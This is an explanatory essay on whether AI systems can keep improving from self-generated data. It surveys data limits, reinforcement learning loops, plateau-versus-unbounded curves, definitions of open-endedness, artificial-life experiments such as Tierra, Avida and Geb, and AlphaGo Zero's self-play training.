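# Can AI systems keep improving on data they generate themselves?

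## What it means to learn from self-generated data

Self-generated data is training material that an AI system, an earlier version of it, or a copy of it produced. A chess program that learns from games against itself uses such data, as does a language model that learns from its own solutions to mathematics problems. The open question is whether such a system can keep improving for as long as it has computing power, or stalls unless it gets something new from outside.

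The question matters partly because language models are usually trained on human writing, which is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. (A token is the unit in which language models process text, usually a piece of a word.) Adjusted for low-quality text and for the benefit of training on good text several times, the estimate is about 400 trillion. The largest training sets of the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, and the paper's median date for full use of the stock is 2028.

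How much that would hurt depends on how much progress has come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They did not test whether machine-written text, which AI companies use widely, can substitute for more human text.

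Human supervision may also run short. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, point out that expert annotation is expensive and that human feedback becomes less and less useful once a model matches the people who give it. A system that generated and checked its own training data would avoid both shortages and be limited only by computing power. Serious reasons to doubt that this is possible include the objection that computation cannot create information and the tendency of models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output to lose variety and accuracy (model collapse).

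### How the loop works

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model scores better on some measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure, the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3, so a lower loss means better prediction.

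Learning from a large body of text in this way is called pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In this stage, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating text. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

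That second stage already uses a good deal of self-generated data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 48,000 mathematics problems to train a model. At each of 200 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, so it learned from about 1.6 million of its own answers. But the problems came from outside, and the system has to supply those too for the loop to run by itself.

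In a full loop, a proposer creates a task and a solver attempts it, usually several times. A verifier then determines which attempts succeeded. The verifier might be the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, a set of software tests, or a vote among the model's own answers. Finally, an update changes the parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the next round begins with a slightly different system. In self-play at a board game, the proposer and the solver are the same program, because each move it makes sets a problem for its opponent, which is a copy of itself.

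Learning from self-generated data can go wrong in at least two ways. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, or all 16 succeed, the scores give no reason to prefer one attempt to another. The proposer therefore has to keep adjusting the difficulty to stay near the limit of what the solver can do, which changes over time. And if the verifier accepts wrong answers, the update will reinforce them as strongly as correct ones.

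A strictly closed loop receives nothing from outside after it starts, except computing power. Yang and colleagues use "closed loop" more loosely. They require the process to run without continuing human correction and each round to build on the last, but they allow teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators from elsewhere. These can bring in a lot of outside knowledge. For example, a human-built proof checker applies human knowledge about logic in every round. Even a strictly closed loop may begin with a model already trained on much of the web. So calling a system "self-improving" tells readers fairly little unless they also know what proposes new material, what checks it, and what enters from outside.

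### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that an AI system can improve on its own data might mean any of these:

1. The loop improves the system at all.
2. It goes on improving the system for a long time.
3. It improves the system without any ceiling.
4. It improves the system at everything, and not only at the loop's own task.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. Even the most modest claim depends on what counts as improvement. Before and after reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues measured how often models succeeded on a single attempt and how many problems they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was that the first number rose and the second fell. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but the model no longer solved a few others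 even once. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model almost never succeeded, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

It is unclear whether that model learned anything new or only came to favour methods it already had. Cheng and colleagues found that, over a sample of 240 questions, 12.7% of its answers after training used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is some evidence that it learned new methods, but a method the original model used one time in a hundred would usually not appear in just 16 answers.

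How long a system can keep improving is a separate question from how widely it improves. A program could in principle get better at one board game forever without learning to do anything else. In the same experiments, training on mathematics always improved mathematics scores, but those gains did not reliably predict results in other areas. When two models from different families were trained on identical problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many of the other tests.

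### Why a finite run rarely reveals a ceiling

The gap between "for a long time" and "without any ceiling" is the hardest to close by experiment. Three shapes of curve explain why.

The simplest shape is a curve that rises and levels off at a fixed height. Another is a power law approaching a floor, which is often used to describe prediction error. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the avoidable error, but some error is unavoidable because, for example, many words can follow "I really like". The last is a curve that grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

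Suppose a model's loss starts at 1.5 and can never fall below 0.5, and each tenfold increase in computing removes a fifth of the loss above that floor. Over two such increases, the loss falls from 1.5 to 1.3 to 1.14. A power law with no floor that starts from the same two values falls from 1.5 to 1.3 to 1.13. After a ten-thousandfold increase, the losses are 0.91 and 0.85, a gap that noise or a change of method could easily hide. The curve with no floor drops below 0.5 only after about a fifty-millionfold increase.

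The best worked case comes from biology. In a long-running experiment, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have grown in the same medium, with a transfer to a fresh supply every day, for tens of thousands of generations. Fitness here means growth rate in competition with a reference strain. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two formulas that an earlier analysis had fitted to the first 50,000 generations, with *t* the number of generations and *w* the fitness relative to the ancestor:

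- with a ceiling at about 1.70: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)
- with no ceiling: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

| Generations | Fitness, curve with a ceiling | Fitness, curve without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves, one with a ceiling and one without, never differ by more than 5% between generations 5,000 and 60,000, which span most of 25 years in the laboratory. To separate them, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from nine of the populations. The bacteria gained 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the curve without one predicted 3.9%. The earlier analysis had also found that fitting the ceiling curve to only the first 20,000 generations would have underestimated all the later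 results.

So an apparent plateau can be an artefact of stopping early. But the result does not prove that bacterial fitness has no limit, and Lenski and colleagues claim only that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time". Even improvement without a ceiling can become too slow to be useful in the time available. Under the second formula, doubling fitness takes roughly 1,500 times as many generations as have already passed.

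Language models raise the same difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve that flattens at a fixed level to describe the share of problems solved, because that shape fitted the data more stably than a power law did. Cheng and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model of training to derive both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of computing power as local approximations to the same process. The fitted curves predicted later training better for some training sets and tests than for others. Some of the levelling off also occurs because scores cannot exceed 100%.

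Progress can also speed up abruptly. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The models are successive products of a company that keeps changing its methods, so they don't show the progress of a single loop. Still, a forecast based on the first four years would have badly underestimated the improvement in the fifth.

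### Open-endedness

A curve needs a score, and for a process that keeps inventing things (species, theorems, strategies) there may be no single score to plot. Researchers have long called such processes open-ended without agreeing on what the word means. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that replaces the score with an observer. The observer watches the system's products arrive one after another and tries to predict the ones still to come. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's expected error about product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

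- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every *T*, and every *t* < *t′* < *T*, ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict.

Their example of why novelty and learnability are both necessary is a television that shows random noise. It fails on novelty even though no two frames are alike, because an observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone occasionally switches it to a channel with an arbitrary new pattern of noise, each switch can be a surprise, but the television then fails on learnability because the old channels don't help the observer predict the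 next one. A research laboratory can meet both conditions for a student who follows its papers, because the later papers are further from what the student could have guessed at the start, and reading the earlier ones helps the student predict them.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design unexpected and learn nothing from any of them. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both surprising and instructive. An alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand them all and find none of them new. The system is open-ended only for the student. Once researchers choose an observer, they can study the question experimentally by measuring how well that observer predicts the system's output.

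Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over any length of time. Any actual test can establish only the finite kind, which is the same problem the bacteriologists had.

Even the infinite kind does not guarantee unbounded growth. For example, the observer's error might be ℓ(*t*, *T*) = 1 − *t*/*T*. For a fixed history, later products are always harder to predict, and a longer history always helps. The system therefore meets both conditions, but the error never reaches 1. Novelty in this sense can continue forever in shrinking amounts, and it need not make the system better at a particular task.

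## Tierra, Avida and Geb: the search for evolution that does not stop

The evolution of life on Earth has produced new kinds of organism for about four billion years, which makes it the best candidate for a process that has stayed open-ended. Since around 1990, researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, robots and chemistry, have tried to reproduce this in software. They usually write a program that copies itself with small errors, then let the copies compete. Evolution starts quite readily under these conditions, but so far it has tended to stop.

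### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist, built one of the first such systems and named it Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer that has room for 60,000 instructions and starts with a single program of 80 instructions, which does nothing except copy itself. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of memory that long, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own processor and does the same.

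Memory stands in for space, and processor time for energy. The simulator gives every program short turns on the processor. Once about 375 copies have filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, beginning with the oldest and those whose instructions often fail. A random bit flips about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in 12 to one in 31 copies of the ancestor contain an error.

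Errors like these break most ordinary software, but Ray designed Tierra's language so that programs would often survive them. It has only 32 instructions, and a jump goes to the nearest stretch of memory that holds a matching pattern, rather than to a numbered address as in ordinary machine languages. The matching pattern may lie inside another program, so programs can run one another's code, although they cannot overwrite it.

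Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor is enough to produce one, because it turns the pattern that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, which do not include the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone. But if a full-length program lies within a few hundred instructions, the offspring finds that program's copying routine when it searches for one, and runs it.

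Other ways of living followed, and Ray had written none of them:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself unaided |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs the copying routine of a nearby host |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself unaided; parasites of length 45 die out around it |
| Parasite that gets past the resistance | 51 | Coexists with the resistant host |
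| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Resets the processor of any parasite that runs its code, so that the parasite copies the hyper-parasite from then on |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copies itself only when it sits next to others of its kind |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures the processor as it passes from one to the next |

The smallest program in Tierra needed only 22 instructions and, according to the University of Delaware Messenger, could reproduce almost six times faster than the ancestor.

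These interactions also preserved variety. Ray put 20 self-copying programs of different lengths together with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he added a parasite to the same community, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

Ray thought Tierra differed from most simulated evolution, in which the programmer decides what counts as success. In Tierra a program succeeds if it leaves copies, and how hard that is depends on the other programs in memory. Those programs therefore act as a proposer, and survival acts as a verifier. Ray supplied the ancestor program, the language, and the rules for dividing processor time and memory.

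But new inventions became rarer. In Ray's long runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, programs with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs with lengths of about 400 to 800 took over, and lengths stayed roughly in that range. Two communities died out, probably because longer programs pick up more errors per copy and Ray had not lowered the mutation rate. Ray called the system open-ended, but Standish (2003) argued in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and its successor Avida produce a rich diversity at first and "ultimately peter out".

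Standish also measured what the longer programs contained. Length is a poor guide, since much of a program may be junk. Suppose that a program has 80 instructions, and that 20 of them could be anything at all without changing how the program behaves toward others. It then holds 60 instructions' worth of information. In general the complexity is *C* = *ℓ* − log₃₂ *ω*, where *ℓ* is the program's length and *ω* is the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way. (The base is 32 because the language has 32 instructions.)

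Over a run of six billion instructions, programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but their complexity did not grow. Standish sorted the programs into 26 types by behaviour. The most complex was the ancestor that Ray had written by hand, with a complexity of 70. The longest of the 26, with 397 instructions, had a complexity of 34. These are rough estimates, and Standish says complexity might need a much longer run to build up. But the result isn't very surprising, because nothing in Tierra rewards a program for being complicated, and a parasite that drops half its code and uses a neighbour's does very well.

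### Avida and the equals function

Avida, which Tierra inspired, adds rewards for doing something besides copying. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how evolution arrives at a function that needs many parts working together. (Richard Lenski also started the bacteria experiment.)

Each Avida program can read strings of 32 bits, and it receives extra processor time if it outputs the correct result of a logical operation on them. The language has only one logical instruction, nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so every other logical operation has to be constructed from it. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions, EQU (for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

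| Function | Fewest nands needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT A; A NAND B | 1 | 2 |
| A AND B; A OR NOT B | 2 | 4 |
| A OR B; A AND NOT B | 3 | 8 |
| A NOR B; A XOR B | 4 | 16 |
| A EQU B | 5 | 32 |

Every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but perform no logic. Each run lasted for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of that ancestor. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations rewarded for all nine functions and in none of the 50 rewarded only for EQU. A gap this large would arise by chance only a few times in a billion. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

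One successful population shows why the easier functions mattered. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. Random mutation has almost no chance of assembling 35 cooperating instructions at once, but a single mutation could complete this set because selection had already preserved many of the instructions for the simpler functions. The mutation just before that one had knocked out NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed it in the successful program, EQU disappeared.

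Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful. That is a fair answer about biology, but it gives less support to the idea that a system could supply its own tasks, because in Avida people chose the nine functions, set the rewards in order of difficulty, and wrote the code that checked the answers.

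They did not need to know the route, though. The researchers also tried all 36 ways of withdrawing the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, with at least one success in every case. So populations needed some easier tasks within reach, but no particular task was essential. Avida rewarded only nine functions, however, and once programs in the population that the researchers followed most closely could perform them all, the only thing left to reward was more efficient copying.

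### How to tell whether evolution has stopped

New programs keep appearing in Tierra for as long as someone leaves it running, because copying errors never cease. A useful measure of open-endedness has to ignore novelty of that sort. The approach of Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, is to count only what lasts. They first choose what to track: genes, whole genotypes, species or larger groups. Each of these components, as they call them, gets a counter *a*ᵢ(*t*) that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Four statistics follow:

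- Diversity, *D*(*t*): the number of components present at time *t*.
- Total activity, *A*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*t*): the sum of their counters.
- Mean activity: *A*(*t*) / *D*(*t*).
- New activity: the summed counters of those components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful, divided by *D*(*t*).

A useless gene can survive for a while by luck. To measure how long, the researchers pair each run with a "neutral shadow", a second population in which births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the real one, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Selection therefore does not affect what persists in the shadow. A component in the real run counts as adaptive only if it lasts longer than would be expected from the shadow.

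Bedau and colleagues then sort evolving systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. In the unbounded case, useful components keep arriving and total activity keeps growing. In the fossil record, total activity grows because diversity grows. A computer with room for a fixed number of organisms cannot add genotypes forever, but its total activity could still grow if the average component lasted longer and longer. Bedau and colleagues mention this pattern but had never observed it.

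*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems and in the Biosphere* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) examined the fossil record and two artificial systems, Evita and Bugs. Diversity and total activity rose strongly in the fossil record but showed no such trend in either artificial system. Evita resembles Tierra but has no parasites, so the comparison left out Tierra's most promising feature. That omission matters less because the 1998 paper added Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Despite all this interaction, Echo also lacked the growth seen in the fossils.

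The comparison was not quite even, which may exaggerate the difference. For the fossils, Bedau and colleagues tracked families of species and took a family's presence in the fossil record as good evidence that it was well adapted. For Echo, they tracked single genotypes, which had to outlast a shadow.

A newer set of measures, MODES, filters out noise differently. An overview by the International Society for Artificial Life explains that a computer can record a population's complete family tree, so researchers can keep only organisms that still have living descendants a set number of generations later. MODES then measures change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately, which is useful because one can occur without another. For example, a population that swings back and forth between two states changes constantly without producing novelty, and Tierra's programs became longer without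 becoming more complex.

### Geb and the value of passing

In 1998 Bedau and his co-authors suspected that no existing artificial system had unbounded dynamics, and thought building one should be among the field's highest priorities. Within a few years Alastair Channon, a computer scientist, reported that his program Geb had passed their test. Channon points out that only the fossil record had passed it before.

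Geb is a grid world whose inhabitants have small neural networks for brains. Each network grows from a genome according to inherited rules and controls when the organism moves, turns, fights or reproduces. As in Tierra, nobody scores the organisms. An organism's lineage continues if it reproduces before a rival kills it.

After Geb passed the test, Channon thought it sensible to look for faults in the test itself. One fault was that after enough random births and deaths, the shadow population drifts so far from the real one that comparing them means little. Another was that the original test compared the two populations as wholes, when it should have checked whether each component did better than chance.

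*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) describes the stricter procedure that Channon developed. The experimenter resets the shadow at regular intervals to match the real population. At each step, a component's counter now goes up by one if the component exists only in the real run, goes down by one if it exists only in the shadow, and otherwise stays the same. A system passes only if its total and median adaptive activity keep growing and its new activity stays above zero. Geb also passed this version.

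Passing this test may not make Geb open-ended, because the formulas don't measure what a component does. A gene that persists for a million steps adds the same amount whether it helps to build an eye or makes an organism slightly more likely to turn left. In practice, "unbounded" also means only that a curve was still rising when the run ended, the same problem the bacteriologists had with their fitness curves. De Pinho and Sinapayen count Geb among the few programs with signs of open-endedness, but they also write that no artificial system seems to have matched the biosphere. If they are right on both points, a program can pass the test and still fall short of what people had hoped to build.

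But the strict version is not easy to pass. De Pinho and Sinapayen applied it to ToLSim, a simulation in which agents with inherited speeds, lifespans and senses eat one another. They ran it 20 times for two million steps each. Without the shadow correction, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, levelled off in 4, and was unclear in the other 8. With the correction, adaptive activity levelled off or fell in all 20 runs, including the 8 that had looked open-ended, and new activity was almost always zero. The researchers judged the curves by eye. They also measured activity only at the level of genes, counting each value of each trait (a speed of 3, say) as a separate gene, and tracking species might give a different result.

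Geb's result seems to be good evidence that adaptation continued throughout the runs. It is much weaker evidence that the organisms were becoming more complex, which needs to be measured separately.

### Why does it stall?

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations, and they aren't exclusive.

**Too few possible forms.** If every genome is a string of five bits, only 32 genotypes can exist, and evolution must run out of new ones. The International Society for Artificial Life's overview lists an unlimited space of genotypes among the conditions researchers have proposed for open-ended evolution. A small space explains why some toy models stall, but it can't fully explain why the systems above do. A 50-instruction Avida genome allows about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ different programs, and Tierra programs reached 23,000 instructions in one run where Ray gave longer programs more processor time.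 A better version of the argument is that there may be a vast number of possible programs but only a few things for them to do. Standish's list of 26 types from a run of six billion instructions is some evidence for this.

**The environment may be too simple and unchanging.** Standish reports a common suspicion that the programs in Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust what it offers. In support, he notes that complexity increased in Avida when experimenters gave the programs a series of computing tasks. Ray tried to provide variety without designing it, by letting Tierra programs spread across the internet. By Standish's account, programs made up of several cooperating "cells" persisted, but complexity did not grow. Perhaps a varied environment does little to increase complexity unless the variety affects which programs survive.

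The bacteria experiment does not fit this explanation well. Fitness was still rising after 60,000 generations in the same medium, so an unchanging environment does not by itself stop adaptation, at least on that timescale. Lenski writes on The LTEE, the experiment's website, that he made the environment as simple as possible, which limited the opportunities for new functions, but that the bacteria proved him wrong by finding new ways to live in it. In the best-known case, one population evolved the ability to feed, in the presence of oxygen, on citrate that had always been in the medium. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate when oxygen is present.

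There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, most of the fitness gain consists of growing faster in the same flask, and the gains have been shrinking. Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* reports that the populations went through many different genetic changes to reach an outcome that the environment determined. Second, the bacteria started with a genome of more than four million letters, shaped by billions of years of evolution elsewhere, with many parts that a new function can reuse. Ray's ancestor had 80 instructions, 48 of which were blanks that served as place markers. An environment as simple as a flask may therefore be far too little for a simple organism, even if it is enough for a complicated one.

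In *Creativity in Evolution*, Tim Taylor objects to models in which the designer fixes the game, because the organisms cannot develop new ones. He considers systems such as Tierra, where organisms only compete for limited resources, more open-ended. Tierra's parasites and cheaters did play new games, but these were all about which organism copies which, and there may not be many ways to survive of that kind.

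Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley turned this idea into a list of conditions in 2014. Organisms must achieve something non-trivial before they can reproduce. New organisms must create new ways of meeting that requirement. Organisms must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world. There must be no limit, in principle, on how large and complex they can become. Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test such conditions by removing them. Its creatures are coloured shapes, and each must find a place whose colours suit its own before it can reproduce. A creature that succeeds becomes part of the landscape, where its colours give later creatures new places to fit.

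Avida's failure in all 50 populations where only EQU earned a reward is what we would expect from these conditions. EQU was non-trivial, and nothing the programs did opened up an easier way to earn a reward. Experiments of this kind can show that a particular world needs a condition, but not that the four together are enough.

Artificial evolution may have needed more computing power, to give it more time and space. Ray's laptop ran about 12 million Tierra instructions an hour, a tiny amount compared with anything in nature. This idea leads to one proposed hallmark of open-endedness, indefinite scalability, which means that a system should keep showing more open-endedness for as long as someone adds resources. Channon tested this in Geb and published the results in 2019. The complexity of the most complex individual levelled off when he enlarged only the world or only the maximum size of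 the organisms' brains. When he enlarged both together, it kept rising as far as he could test, but only with the logarithm of the size, so each equal gain in complexity required multiplying the resources again.

That is about the best evidence for this explanation, and growth that slow would look much like a plateau. More computing helps when evolution can build on intermediate steps, but in Avida the populations that never found EQU had searched through more programs than the ones that did.

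### Neural networks as the raw material

Some recent systems replace the hand-made instruction set with neural networks, which makes far richer behaviour possible from the start. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a grid world whose inhabitants are copies of a language model. They look for food, exchange messages, have offspring, and die after at most 100 time steps. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, that later agents may read, revise or destroy. The model's parameters never change, so changes can build up over the generations only in the notes and in inherited personality traits.

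A second language model compared each note with all the earlier ones in the same run and gave it a novelty score from 0 to 5. In the standard version of the world most notes scored zero, and only about 0.4% scored above 3. The notes did build on one another, and the longest line of descent in a run averaged 175 notes. Several variants of the world help to explain this:

- When agents could write notes but not read them, lines of descent stayed short. The populations actually lived longer, for 2,251 steps on average against 1,671.
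- When food was plentiful and agents remembered more, about 1% of notes counted as highly novel, but the longest lines averaged only 102.
- When the instructions urged agents to be creative, they wrote many notes, neglected to eat and reproduce, and died out after 108 steps on average.

*TerraLingua* concludes that the standard world supports open-ended cultural evolution, but the numbers are rather thin evidence for that. No run lasted more than 3,000 steps. A line of 175 notes might contain many small rewordings, and a language model had to infer who had borrowed from whom. Novelty scores also depend heavily on timing. A note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored the maximum of 5 at step 0, when there was nothing to compare it with. The agents also started with a language model's knowledge of human society, so an agent that writes a manifesto or sets up an energy-sharing scheme could be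 recalling one.

*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) starts from a system much closer to Tierra, a Petri Dish cellular automaton in which several small neural networks keep learning while they compete for territory on a grid. Left alone, these worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise, or end up with a single winner. The researchers therefore ran 30 worlds side by side for 500 rounds. Every five rounds, they replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring worlds. A world scored well if its behaviour differed from an archive of past behaviour and it looked different from the other current worlds.

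Under this pressure the worlds produced spirals, gliding shapes, and clusters that sent out colonies. The average score dipped at first and then rose steadily, but a rise is expected when worlds are selected for that score. The archive has limited capacity and drops its oldest entries first, so a world could earn credit for repeating something the archive no longer held. The worlds kept changing with the help of an outside standard, since the system judges what looks different partly with an image model trained on natural pictures. Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that this may build human ideas of novelty into the system.

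### What carries over to trained AI systems

The Avida result applies fairly directly to language models. A population rewarded only for EQU is in much the same position as a language model that fails every attempt at a problem. Both need tasks they can sometimes do. POET, a program that invents new obstacle courses as its agents improve, is one attempt to produce such tasks automatically.

Tierra's parasites and hosts also resemble self-play, because each side's improvement creates a new problem for the other. But they are a caution too, since an arms race rewards whatever beats the current opponents, and in Tierra that was often a shorter program that did less for itself.

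Tierra and AI training have different purposes, which limits the comparison between them. Tierra did not require its programs to become more capable, so it did not fail by its own standard when they didn't. The people who train an AI system choose what to reward, and they can require correct proofs or working software. This makes AI training closer to Avida, which also has a human-made checker. But AI training need not share Avida's short list of nine logic functions, which runs out quickly, because mathematics offers many more tasks.

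Variation also works differently, because mutations in Avida are blind, whereas training uses scores to change a model's parameters in a direction that is likely to help. The failure rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many attempts a trained model would need. A language model also starts with a great deal of human knowledge, so *E. coli* is a closer parallel than an 80-instruction program.

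Finally, researchers in artificial life want new kinds of things to keep appearing. A developer may be content with the less demanding goal of a system that gets steadily better at one task under fixed rules, as the bacteria do in their flasks.

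## AlphaZero: learning from the rules of a game alone

Board games suit that goal well because the rules stay the same and every finished game has a definite result. The AI company DeepMind built two programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, that reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, without studying any human games. They are probably the clearest evidence that a system can improve greatly using data it generates itself.

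AlphaGo Zero played Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, learned to predict the moves of human experts before beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains how AlphaGo Zero learned without expert moves.

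### How search teaches the network

The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v*, which estimates the result for the player about to move on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, looks ahead before each move. It runs 1,600 simulations, each in three steps:

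1. Starting from the current position, follow a line of play through positions the search has already examined. At each one, take the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. Here *Q* is the average value of the positions that this move has led to so far. *U* is a bonus that is large when the network gives the move a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.
2. On reaching a new position, ask the network for its *p* and *v*. If the game is over, use the rules to score it instead.
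3. Carry the value back along the line, updating the average and the visit count of every move on it.

The search spends more and more of its simulations on good moves, so the visit counts serve as a recommendation, *π*. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations began with a certain move, *π* gives that move a probability of 0.75. The program picks its first 30 moves at random in these proportions and after that plays the most visited move. It also adds noise to the network's suggestions so that the search sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly.

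Both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, and training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises errors in the network's prediction of who would win. The second, summed over the possible moves *a*, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those produced by the search. The third keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

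Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. In the search, A leads to the loss of a group of stones a few moves later, so the search's final probabilities are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The second term is then 1.75, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network also estimated the position's value at 0.4 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. Training reduces both terms, so the network is more likely to favor B next time, before any search.

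A round can improve the network because the search produces better answers for it to learn from. The network's own answer takes one evaluation, while the search's answer draws on up to 1,600 evaluations and on the exact effect of each move on the board. Training brings the network's answer closer to the search's. The next search then starts from better suggestions, so the same number of simulations produces a better answer.

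Search could not improve play using the network's estimates alone, because averaging 1,600 uninformative estimates gives another uninformative estimate. Reliable information comes from the end of each game, when the rules determine the winner. The network can first learn to judge positions close to the end, and searches from earlier positions can then rely on those judgements. Everything the program learns about good play follows from the rules, although nobody could have worked it out just by reading them.

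### What the loop achieved

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

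| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

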